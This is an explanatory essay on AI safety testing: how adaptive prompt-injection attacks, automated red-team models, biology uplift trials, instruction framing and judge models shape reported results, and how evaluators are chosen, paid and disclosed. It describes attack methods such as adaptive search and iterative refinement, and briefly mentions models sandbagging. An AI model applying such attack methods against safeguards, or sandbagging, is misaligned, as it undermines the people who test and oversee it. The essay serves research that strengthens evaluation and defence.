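A prompt injection is text that an attacker plants where a model will read it, such as in an email, to turn the model against its user. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks. The developers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never worked. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Because this was a test of safeguards, a high success rate means a weak defence.

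Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with more than 500 entrants. The seven highest scorers won a total of $14,600, and whoever found the shortest working attack on each challenge won $200. They could compare the entrants with an automated search on 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a defence and a model. The search used a language model to propose attacks and built on the ones that came closest to working.

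| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| A fixed attack, written in advance | 0% |
| Automated search | 69% |
| Best individual who tried all 29 | 75% |
| All entrants together | 100% |

Anyone who tested only with the fixed attack would have concluded that every defence held.

The 100% counts a scenario as broken if any entrant succeeded, so it is pass@k with a crowd making the attempts. Most single submissions failed, and only 0.4% worked against one pairing of model and defence. But if 500 people each made one independent attempt at that rate, the chance of at least one success would be about 87%. The search ran only once on each scenario, with up to 800 queries to the target, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs would have raised its score.

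Comparing the search with individuals is fairer than comparing it with the whole crowd. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best beat the search by about two scenarios and the other two did worse than it. All three put more effort into some scenarios than others. They also had less information than the search. Entrants didn't know which defences they might be facing, whereas the search received the detector's suspicion score for each attempt against some defences. The competition is good evidence that a crowd can find attacks that one run of one program misses, but weak evidence that people are better attackers than programs.

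By July 2026 a program was outperforming people on a similar set of scenarios. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the same name that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, using about as much computing as it spends on reinforcement learning for its main models. The researchers took scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025, removed the attacks people had written, and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human average when it had to submit an attack without testing it first, and did much better when it could test its attacks on the target and revise them. GPT-Red did better still and clearly beat the human entrants.

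But the human figure is an average, and Nasr and colleagues had warned that averages from open competitions understate what skilled attackers can do because many entrants are beginners. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would not.

OpenAI later replayed the human attacks against GPT-5.6, which it had trained to resist GPT-Red, and none of them worked. This test is easier for the model to pass than one where people attack it directly, because the entrants wrote those attacks for other models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6. A company that says its model withstood "human red-teaming" could mean either kind of test.

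### Novices in a laboratory

Automated tools can't yet replace people in testing whether a model would help someone do dangerous laboratory work. Researchers study this with uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit, recruited 153 people around Boston with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. All participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

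Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without (6.6%). With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have either cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

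Other results suggest that the models helped a little. The group with models was ahead on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In cell culture, 69% of that group succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without models, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

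Forecasters had expected much more. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were 12% without models and 27% with them.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to test many readers' conclusion that hands-on skill was the obstacle and that no amount of written advice would get a novice past it. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list before joining them together. By the original count, 56 of the people with models chose correctly and only 12 went on to finish, a success rate of 21% for the hands-on part. But many of the 56 had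 also ordered wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 people used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the hands-on success rate could be as high as 41%.

Models had often given the wrong advice, and novices hadn't noticed. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. They also handle badly written prompts much better than the mid-2025 models did. If newer models take less skill to use, the gap between skilled and unskilled testers may be shrinking, and a trial on last year's model would overstate that gap.

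One of this trial's researchers notes, in reflections published by METR (2026), that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, when the models it had tested were at least six months old.

### Novices at a computer

Novices did far better with models when the work was done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of biology tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. With models, they were about four times as accurate as with the internet alone. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with models beat experts without them.

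The two studies used models of about the same age, so the difference in their results probably comes mostly from the tasks. Novices can copy a model's answers to written questions, but hands-on tasks also require manual skill. The comparison with experts also has weaknesses. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices may have had longer. Just ten people without a science background did the multiple-choice and written tasks, over two months, which gave them plenty of time to get used to the models. For these ten, Zhang and colleagues alternated the two conditions in a fixed order instead of assigning them at random.

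The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. In those cases, the novices lowered the score, presumably by asking poor questions, overruling good answers or trusting the wrong model. An uplift trial with novices, like a test with a bad scaffold, can therefore understate a model's capabilities.

Researchers also define novices differently. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, studied planning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. To count as a novice in biology, a participant needed at least one college course in a relevant subject but could not have completed a major or minor in the field. Hong's team used hands-on laboratory time as its criterion, and half of its novices were studying biological subjects.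 Zhang's team relied on participants' own descriptions of their backgrounds.

Some of Amazon's participants had a model from the start, some had none, and some wrote a plan without one and revised it with one on a second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group each came from. Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, although graders sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as equal to an expert's. The researchers deliberately excluded people with medium or high skill, so the biology finding applies only to people who have taken a course or two.

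Small trials can also lead to conclusions that the data don't support. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a planning exercise in which ten novices used Beam, a new model, and ten used the rival model Kimi K3. The result was not statistically significant. Citing the small sample and an outlier, the report concludes that neither model gives novices material help. But those are reasons to be unsure, and comparing two models can't show whether either is better than a search engine. Even if all ten Beam users had failed, that would have been weak evidence. If one novice in ten could produce a workable plan with Beam, a group of ten would still contain no such person 35% of the time.

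### Trained biologists, and why the novice result doesn't carry over

Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes two groups of specialists who worked on catastrophic biological scenarios with the same helpful-only snapshot of the model. The first was a panel of more than a dozen experts in fields such as virology and defensive weapons research, most of whom reached a plan they judged to have only narrow gaps. The second was ten biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or defence, who had up to 16 hours each. Outside graders judged none of the second group's plans to be both heavily model-assisted and likely to succeed.

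This comes close to holding the model fixed and changing the testers, but the groups differed in more than expertise. The experts had a guided exercise and rated their own plans, while outsiders graded the biologists' plans. Since both groups had the model, the gap between them doesn't measure uplift. Anthropic says experts can find credible routes to such harm anyway, so it asked them how much the model had added. On a scale of 0 to 4, the median answer was 2, meaning the model saved them meaningful time. Two experts gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4.

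A separate trial measured how much AI helped biologists with similar training write a full laboratory procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, significantly fewer than the six who had only the internet, but nobody in either group wrote a complete procedure.

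The results for older models in that trial suggest how noisy such small groups are. Ten people using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical errors, while ten using its predecessor, Opus 4.5, averaged 5.6. The newer model may not have been worse, since the Opus 4.5 group consisted of different people and spread the same 16 hours of work over four days instead of three.

So trained biologists with a 2026 model improved at writing a procedure, while novices with 2025 models showed no clear improvement at carrying one out. The training, the model and the task all changed at once, and none of these trials put novices and experts through the same task with the same model. There are still good reasons not to assume that a null result for novices holds for experts. A simple model shows the main one:

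chance of success = chance of a workable plan × chance of carrying it out

Suppose people find a workable plan half the time on their own and every time with a model's help. A novice who can carry out a workable plan 40% of the time goes from a 20% chance of success to 40%. Someone with good laboratory skills, who can carry it out 90% of the time, goes from 45% to 90%. The same help adds 20 percentage points for the novice and 45 for the skilled person, because the novice more often fails to carry out the plan.

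The gain for experts could also be smaller. If an expert would have found a workable plan 95% of the time without help, the model can add at most five percentage points. The gain depends on what is holding each person back, and a trial on novices measures only the obstacles novices face.

Hong and colleagues add that experts can spot a wrong answer, ask a more precise question and know what to ask next. This might explain why other studies have found that models speed up trained researchers. In their own trial, prior biology experience made no detectable difference to how much models helped with cell culture. But no participant had more than two weeks of relevant practice, so the trial couldn't have shown what effect years of practice would have. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

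Anthropic later wrote in the card for Mythos 5 that without safeguards the model can significantly help well-resourced attackers. Someone who read only the novice trial would not have expected that.

### How a red team's makeup shapes what it finds

Companies often choose between kinds of tester, usually with time and money in mind. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, which tested Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Claude, and a range of models at the DEF CON hacking conference.

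Crowdworkers and event visitors had limited time and could reach the models only through an ordinary programming interface. They tended to try whatever succeeded easily. In one exercise, people were told to find anything harmful but kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and harder kinds may have gone completely untested.

Subject experts usually had looser limits on time and computing, and some got versions of the model without safeguards. They chose different risks and explored them in more depth. When companies used language models as the red team, computing and the number of prompts limited the testing. This testing also relied on a second program to detect offensive replies, and it could detect only the kinds in its training data.

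Experts in these exercises had more knowledge, more time and better access, so the case studies can't show how much knowledge alone contributed. Readers also can't easily compare the effort involved. Feffer and colleagues found that companies usually disclosed what crowdworkers cost, such as their hourly pay, but not what experts cost.

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming or closely related work. More than half had less than a year's experience. Their average age was 26, and only two were women. The paper gives employers for 15 of them: six worked inside technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for independent red-teaming firms, and two were interns or outside experts on government projects.

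Ren and colleagues conclude that organisations often hold red-teaming back. They describe resistance and inertia inside companies, the marginalisation of vulnerable red-teamers, and subtle harms to vulnerable users that nobody notices until after release. They also draw on earlier research in which companies treated ethics work as a low-status chore and raising a concern could be personally risky. A junior contractor in that position has reasons to report fewer problems, or only those that nobody will dispute.

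The interviews don't test that last step, though it is plausible. Ren and colleagues found participants through social networks and personal referrals, and selected people whose work dealt with harm to users, mostly from harmful content. To find out whether employment conditions change results, someone would have to give the same model to teams employed on different terms and count what each team found.

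### Which difference between testers matters

Calling a team "expert" combines several things that could each change a result. The studies say something about five of them.

A tester's knowledge of the field affects both the ideas they bring to the model and how they rate its help. Graders in the trial with ten biologists noticed that Mythos Preview would elaborate on an unworkable idea without challenging it, so someone who started with a bad idea got a detailed bad plan. Several of Anthropic's experts reported that the model helped most in the areas they knew least about, but one cautioned that this might be because people can't recognise errors outside their own field. This problem is worse with novices, who may report that the model was useful because they can't recognise its errors.

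Skill with models is separate from knowledge of biology, and using a model more doesn't seem to mean using it well. Participants in the Active Site trial all had the same four hours of training, then used anywhere from almost no tokens to 1.4 million, but heavier users did no better at cell culture. Even PhD-level biologists may add little to what a model can do alone. When Anthropic had Mythos Preview write the virus procedure by itself, with extra tools, it averaged 4.0 critical errors over five runs, about the same as the biologists who used it.

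The clearest evidence on how attacker skill affects results comes from automated attackers, because researchers can test them under identical conditions. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, a general-purpose attacker, and GPT-Red, a specialist, the same ten data-theft tasks and the same scaffold. Both made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the hard ones while GPT-Red kept making progress. If the researchers had tested only the easy tasks, they would have found little difference between the two.

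More time helps most when testers can learn from their failures. In another experiment by Wallace and colleagues, an attacker with a fixed number of queries did better when it could see each result and revise than when it made separate attempts from scratch. But the search in Nasr and colleagues' study usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, and they suspect that parallel attempts would have helped more than extra rounds of revision. Adding a second tester with different ideas may therefore help more than doubling the first one's hours.

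The effect of incentives is harder to judge, because none of these studies varied the pay and a real attacker would have a stronger motive than any of their participants. The competition rewarded short attacks, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting. Most of Zhang's participants on written tasks were staff on hourly pay with no bonus for good answers, so they had little reason to cheat but also little reason to push the models harder. Active Site paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study.

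Testers also need to agree on what counts as success. *Gandalf*, a public game in which players try to trick a model into giving up a password, avoids this problem. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) explains that players need the password to reach the next level, so the game records whether each attack worked without anyone having to judge it. Few dangerous abilities can be checked this way. In the 2025 competition, automatic scoring sometimes failed and human judges had to rule on appeals. Nasr and colleagues also warn that attackers can fool models used as graders. Where testers decide for themselves whether an answer is harmful, two equally skilled teams can see the same answers and report different failure rates, and their instructions may determine how strictly they judge.

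## What red-teamers are told to do: an experiment with 22,500 attacks

The organisers of a red-teaming exercise have to tell the testers what to look for and how to go about it. The wording could matter, because people often answer the same question differently when it is rephrased, which psychologists call the framing effect. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) followed up the 2024 review by Feffer and colleagues by looking for this effect in red-teaming. They compared the instructions used in earlier work, then ran an experiment in which a model carried out the attacks.

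### How instructions differ

The comparison covered 228 works, of which 38 used human red-teamers and 190 used automated ones. Feffer and colleagues found that the instructions vary in thirteen ways. Four concern the text itself: how narrowly the subject is specified, how long the text is, whether it includes examples, and whether it defines harm. The other nine are the expertise requested, the target system and how testers access it, the rules on what testers may do, their role, how success is judged, the reporting format, the limits on time or queries, whether testers work at the same time, and what they receive for taking part.

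Instructions to red-teamers vary widely in most respects. Anthropic once told crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly", while other organisers named one risk and listed its subcategories. One automated attacker got only the start of a list of questions to complete, while another got more than 500 words of instructions. Time limits ran from 30 minutes to two weeks. Organisers often told people what not to do, such as deleting data, but commonly told automated attackers that no legal or ethical limits applied. Two exercises may therefore test the same system for the same harm with almost entirely different instructions.

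Readers often can't check what red-teamers were told to do. Some researchers publish their full prompts, some withhold them to prevent misuse, and others mention red-teaming without describing the instructions.

### The experiment

Feffer and colleagues started with five real sets of instructions, all written for people:

| Source | Original task | Words | Examples | Definitions of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
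| Anthropic | Make an assistant say harmful things | 169 | Yes | No |
| Meta | Make a chatbot use offensive language | 138 | No | Yes |
| KAIST, a South Korean university | Draw out stereotypes about regional universities | 73 | No | No |
| Gray Swan, an AI security company | Find security holes in a university's computer systems | 159 | No | No |
| AISI | Make AI agents misbehave in a competition | 373 | Yes | Yes |

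GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open-weight model, rewrote each of the five templates for three kinds of harm (loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the low-detail instructions named only physical harm, the medium-detail ones narrowed this to loss of life, and the high-detail ones added a request for steps to make the poison ricin.

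GLM-4.7-Flash then followed each set to write 100 attack prompts. These failed when sent as they were, so the researchers refined them with PAIR, an existing method in which the attacker sees how the target responded and tries again. They used each of the 4,500 starting prompts against five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. The attacker, the method and its settings stayed the same throughout. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated each reply from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more counted as a success. After technical failures, 20,812 attacks remained.

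### Which instructions produced more successful attacks

| Property | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

To estimate the effects separately, Feffer and colleagues fitted a mixed model, a kind of regression that also allows for differences between groups. If p is the chance that an attack succeeds, then:

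log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = detail + length + examples + definitions + template + type of harm + target

All four properties were statistically significant predictors, though definitions only barely (p = 0.042). Length was the strongest. In the regression, short instructions did better than long ones, the reverse of the raw rates, and both did better than medium-length ones. Feffer and colleagues suggest that short instructions let the attacker draw freely on its existing knowledge, while long ones give it material for an elaborate pretext. Medium-length instructions may restrict it without helping much. Their evidence is a few sample attacks, so this explanation is still a guess.

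The p-values are probably too small because the regression treats the attacks as more independent than they were. It doesn't account for differences among the 45 sets of instructions, or for attacks on five targets starting from the same prompt.

The overall pattern for detail, in which both extremes beat the middle, comes entirely from psychological harm:

| Type of harm | Low detail | Medium | High |
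|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

The effect of detail also depends on the target model. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five, attacks for physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with low detail and about 5% with medium or high. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm triggered the model's refusals. On Mistral Small, the rate rose with detail, from 11.5% to 15.7%. Organisers therefore can't draw a general rule from these results about how specific their instructions should be.

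The levels differ in subject as well as detail. For loss of autonomy, the medium level was about infringing copyright and other intellectual property, and the high level asked for a long passage from the novel *Snow Crash*. Each type of harm had only one such example, so a different novel or poison might have given a different curve.

### Why the effects of examples and definitions are uncertain

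The researchers chose the type of harm and the level of detail for each set of instructions, but examples and definitions came with the templates. Only Anthropic's and AISI's templates had examples, and only Meta's and AISI's had definitions. The success rate was 21.7% for the templates with examples and 15.1% for those with definitions. AISI's template is in both groups, so the gap comes from the other two. If each template had about the same number of valid attacks, Anthropic's must have succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than Meta's.

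Anthropic's template has examples but no definitions, while Meta's has definitions but no examples. If Anthropic's template worked better for some other reason, examples would therefore look helpful and definitions harmful. An obvious possible reason is that Meta's template limits messages to 30 words and tells testers to avoid clearly offensive wording. Some of the starting prompts it produced, such as "I'm feeling really maxed out", were hardly attacks at all.

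To settle the question, the researchers could add examples to Meta's template and remove them from Anthropic's, leaving the rest unchanged. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and describe this part of their evidence as observational.

### How much instructions matter compared with the model

A typical change of target (one standard deviation in the regression) multiplied the odds of success by about 1.31. The figure was 1.24 for the type of harm and 1.16 for differences between templates that the measured properties didn't capture. From a starting rate of 17%, these changes would raise the success rate to about 21%, 20% and 19% respectively.

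Feffer and colleagues conclude that instructions account for nearly as much variation as the choice of target, but that comparison depends heavily on which targets they chose. When they added a proprietary frontier model as a sixth target, a typical change of target multiplied the odds by about 5.7, because the new model was much harder to attack. Instructions may matter about as much as the choice among weakly defended models, but they matter far less than the choice between a weakly defended model and a well-defended one.

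Most of the variation has other causes. The four measured properties explained about 6% of it, and adding the template, type of harm and target raised this to 10%.

### The replication with a frontier model

When all six targets were analyzed together, the four effects kept their direction and remained significant. On the frontier model alone, definitions still had a detectable effect, while the effects of detail and examples were barely detectable. Length, the strongest predictor for the open-weight models, had no detectable effect on the frontier model (p = 0.33).

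The researchers also had a version of the frontier model rewrite the instructions and carry out the attacks, and it succeeded more often than GLM-4.7-Flash had. The effects of detail and length remained clear, but those of examples (p = 0.083) and definitions (p = 0.182) were no longer significant. The latter two effects became highly significant only when the researchers dropped the template term from the regression.

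Feffer and colleagues dropped the template term because examples and definitions never vary within a template, so the regression can't easily separate their effects from the template's. That is true, but without the term, the effects of everything else that Anthropic's and AISI's templates share are attributed to examples. This replication strengthens the case that detail and length matter, but adds little on examples and definitions.

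### The argument for disclosing instructions

Feffer and colleagues argue that instructions are part of the method and that a success rate reported without them is "uninterpretable", which goes further than their data. A success rate of 90%, or of zero, would be useful to know even without the instructions. But a difference of a few percentage points between two exercises could easily come from how the instructions were worded.

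Their argument is stronger on coverage, meaning which harms the testers look for. If testers find little in some area, they may never have been told to look there. A company that reports finding no dangerous biological advice should therefore say whether it asked its red team to look for any. This applies to capability tests as much as to tests of safeguards like this one.

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) gave 225 human red-teamers computer-generated instructions that named a rule for the model to break and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target. They then sorted the conversations by subject, along with samples from two earlier exercises. About 25% of the STAR conversations fell into a cluster mainly about gender bias, compared with 4% from an Anthropic exercise and 1% from one at DEF CON. The exercises also used different people and models, so this wasn't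 a controlled comparison, but the most common subjects closely matched the instructions.

Where publishing the exact text would help attackers, Feffer and colleagues propose describing it on the thirteen dimensions instead. A company could say that it gave its testers a one-page brief on a named risk, with three examples and no definition of success, without revealing the examples. Feffer and colleagues print their five templates in full but withhold most of the attacks. They also withhold the frontier model's name until formal publication, so outsiders can't yet repeat that part of the work.

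### The judge and the simulated red team

All the success rates depend on one model's judgement, and that model counted very different things as successes. One was a detailed account of extracting ricin, thinly disguised as fiction. Another was a branding form for an energy drink that copied Red Bull's name and described its logo.

Other judges might have given different results. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated judges to the same replies from two models. The attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, compared with 4.2% and 5.0% when a person labelled the replies. One judge rated the newer model significantly more vulnerable than the older one, largely because it counted refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons as successful attacks. The person's labels showed little difference between the models.

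Using one judge throughout makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't remove the problem. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how a judge's mistakes affect the measured rate:

measured rate = true rate × share of successes caught + (1 − true rate) × share of failures wrongly flagged

Suppose two sets of instructions both have a true success rate of 15%, and the judge catches 90% of the successes from each. If it wrongly flags 1% of the failures from one set and 9% from the other, the measured rates are about 14% and 21%. This gap is nearly as large as the one Feffer and colleagues found for examples. Nobody has shown that their judge made such uneven mistakes, but instructions that lead to more dark fiction, for instance, could produce more false alarms. People could check for this by labelling a random sample of replies from each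 set.

A model may also respond to instructions differently from a person. Some starting prompts written from AISI's template asked for an explanation of climate change or a logo for a coffee shop, requests a human red-teamer would be unlikely to make. Part of the measured effect may therefore reflect how well a small model followed instructions written for people.

In the original exercises, the testers varied along with the instructions. Anthropic's instructions went to crowdworkers. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes how KAIST's went to students and graduates who faced the prejudice they were testing for. Gray Swan's went to security professionals, who had up to ten hours of active work, according to *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025). Feffer and colleagues gave all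 five sets of instructions to the same attacker, which held expertise fixed and let them study the instructions alone.

The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence about how the identity of human testers affects results, and it can't show whether instructions affect all testers equally. Feffer and colleagues cite design research in which expertise changed how people interpreted and questioned the framing of a problem. A security professional might ignore a poor brief and choose tests based on experience, while a crowdworker might follow it exactly.

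## Who did the testing: what system cards disclose about evaluators

Reports tend to describe the testers even less fully than the tests. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examines 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, published between October 2023 and February 2025. Some came from the companies that built the models and others from third-party evaluators such as METR and AISI.

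Staufer and colleagues drew on 25 earlier works to list what a report should contain. The list has three general principles (give reasons, assumptions and limitations) and six kinds of detail. On each item, a report scored 2 for a comprehensive account, 1 for a minimal one and 0 for nothing. These are the averages for the six kinds of detail:

| Detail | What it covers | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
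| What | The system, the purpose and the type of test | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Review | Independent checks and ways to correct errors | 1.10 |
| Who | The testers' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Access | Access to the model, computing, time and funding | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the company or evaluator chose and paid the testers | 0.15 |

Twelve reports gave the testers' expertise, but only three gave their background, such as whether they had tested models before. Seven gave some information about the testers' access or resources, but none did so comprehensively. Most of the reports didn't make clear how long the testers had or whether the model they used would refuse dangerous requests.

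The reports score lowest on integrity, and even that score is probably too high. Only three included any information about selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and it was mostly about the people who provided human scores for comparison, not the testers.

Outside evaluators were no more open about this than the companies. Seven of the reports carry the names of METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception) or the British and American government institutes, and all seven scored zero for integrity. The evaluators may have assumed their names were enough. Staufer and colleagues also interviewed ten experts, some of whom said people mostly judge evaluators informally, by their reputation and past work. That may work for specialists, but not for readers who have never heard of METR.

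Like STREAM, the scale measures only reporting, not the quality of the work. It is also coarse, since a score of 1 can cover anything from a passing mention to a fairly good account. The sample was small, at 20 reports, and is now old. Anthropic's 2026 cards, for example, give the number of biologists in some trials, their training and how many hours they had, which is more than most of those reports included.

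Disclosing this information needn't expose anyone. Staufer and colleagues suggest anonymising testers' backgrounds and reporting them for the group as a whole.

### Who ran the tests in 75 system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The other 166 or so average just over two per card. The same few outside evaluators appear in several companies' cards, and some receive money from companies they help evaluate.

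These figures give every test equal weight. A set of multiple-choice questions that takes an hour to run counts the same as an outside review that takes weeks, so the 68% doesn't mean internal tests supplied 68% of the evidence behind a decision. The study also includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, so its total leaves out any outside test that a card never mentions.

It can also be hard to say whether a test is internal. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a policy paper from the Oxford Martin School, notes that the line between developing an evaluation and conducting it is sometimes blurred. When OpenAI ran SecureBio's virology questions on Astra, SecureBio had written the test but OpenAI chose the setup. In its own run on a pre-release version, SecureBio controlled both. A system card that credits SecureBio in both cases should state who ran each test, because whoever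 runs a test decides how to elicit the model's capabilities.

The same evaluators recur partly because there are few to choose from. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that the main specialised evaluators were all in the United States and the United Kingdom. They also tend to focus on particular subjects, so a company that wants an outside biology test has few options. An evaluator that falls out with one of the big companies loses a large part of its potential work.

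The funding comes from a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is significantly more concentrated than it would be by chance. But some concentration is expected because few funders are interested in this subject. It doesn't show that any funder influenced a result.

### What companies mean by outside testing

A card that mentions "external testing" could be referring to several different things. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build advanced models, describes the main kinds in its report on third-party assessments:

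| Kind of work | What the outsiders do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Run the company's tests again | Abilities that the company's own method fails to bring out |
| Methodology review | Check whether the tests measure the right thing | Mistakes in running the tests |
| Holistic review | Check whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Differences between the documents and what the company really does |
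| Open-ended assessment | Apply tests of their own | Anything their own methods or access don't cover |
| Adversarial testing | Try to get around the safeguards | Attacks the team doesn't think of |
| Supplementation | Help with the company's own tests | Errors that only an independent team would catch |

The distinction between replication and open-ended assessment matters most for elicitation. If a company used a poor scaffold and outsiders rerun the test with the same one, they will probably get the same low score. The result looks better confirmed, although nobody has tried to get more out of the model. Replication can still catch errors, and the Forum says it often reveals that small changes to a prompt affect the result. To replicate a test properly, however, outsiders need a nearly identical model and full documentation, including the exact prompts, which the Forum admits is often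 hard to arrange.

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the company's own programme. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. It gave testers early versions of the model and some of its own results. Testers working on biology and hacking could use the model with and without its safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's written reasoning, which can reveal sandbagging that testers would miss if they saw only the answers.

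OpenAI tested whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, to reach the High level in biology or hacking. Few organisations outside the large companies have the computing and expertise to try this, so OpenAI did the fine-tuning itself and asked outsiders to review its methods and results. It changed the fine-tuning process in response to their comments, recorded which recommendations it adopted, and explained why it rejected the others. This is a documented case of outsiders changing a company's elicitation, though OpenAI's post doesn't include the effect on the scores.

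In a third kind of testing, subject experts try the model on tasks of their own. For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, biology experts used a helpful-only version and rated how much it would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. Experts are well placed to judge the help to someone like themselves, but their ratings for novices are forecasts. Forecasts for the Active Site trial were far too high, so the novice ratings need checking against trials with real novices.

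### What pay, confidentiality and time pressure can do

Two equally skilled teams might report different results because they work under different terms. There is good evidence that these terms exist, some evidence that they affect what the public sees, and hardly any that they change the scores.

The rules on publication are the best documented. Outside evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements with OpenAI, which reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI says the review is meant to protect confidential information and check the facts. It has also published extracts from its contracts, which few companies have done. Under one contract, the terms and anything an evaluator produces with an unreleased model are confidential. An evaluator who wanted to disclose the details that Staufer and colleagues looked for might therefore need OpenAI's permission.

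Another extract exempts results from a generally available version of the model, so an evaluator could repeat the test after release and publish. But the public version has its safeguards on, which makes it a poor substitute for testing in biology or hacking, where testers most need a version without them.

A company's right to approve testers' reports can distort the public record even if every tester is honest, because the company could approve favorable reports faster than unfavorable ones. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it has done this, and OpenAI cites published reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular. But readers don't see blocked reports, so these examples can't show how often a company blocks one.

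OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and some decline. It says payment never depends on the result, but an evaluator may still hope that a reassuring finding will bring another contract. The AI Evaluator Forum, which evaluators set up in December 2025, has proposed minimum conditions for independent work. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), they cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and when evaluators should step aside because of a conflict. A proposal published by Tech Policy Press would have the companies pay into a common fund for assessments. Evaluators would then rely less on money from the company whose model they assess, but they would still depend on the industry as a whole.

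Free use of a model creates a harder problem than cash. SE Gyges, a newsletter writer and critic of METR, points out that METR refuses money from AI companies but accepts tokens, which the companies sell. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that accepting tokens worth millions of dollars is incompatible with independence. But an evaluator that had to buy its tokens might set lower token budgets or make fewer attempts, and AISI's studies show how much ability that can hide. Free tokens that weaken an evaluator's independence may therefore also allow it to elicit the model's abilities properly. Disclosing the amount would help readers judge both effects.

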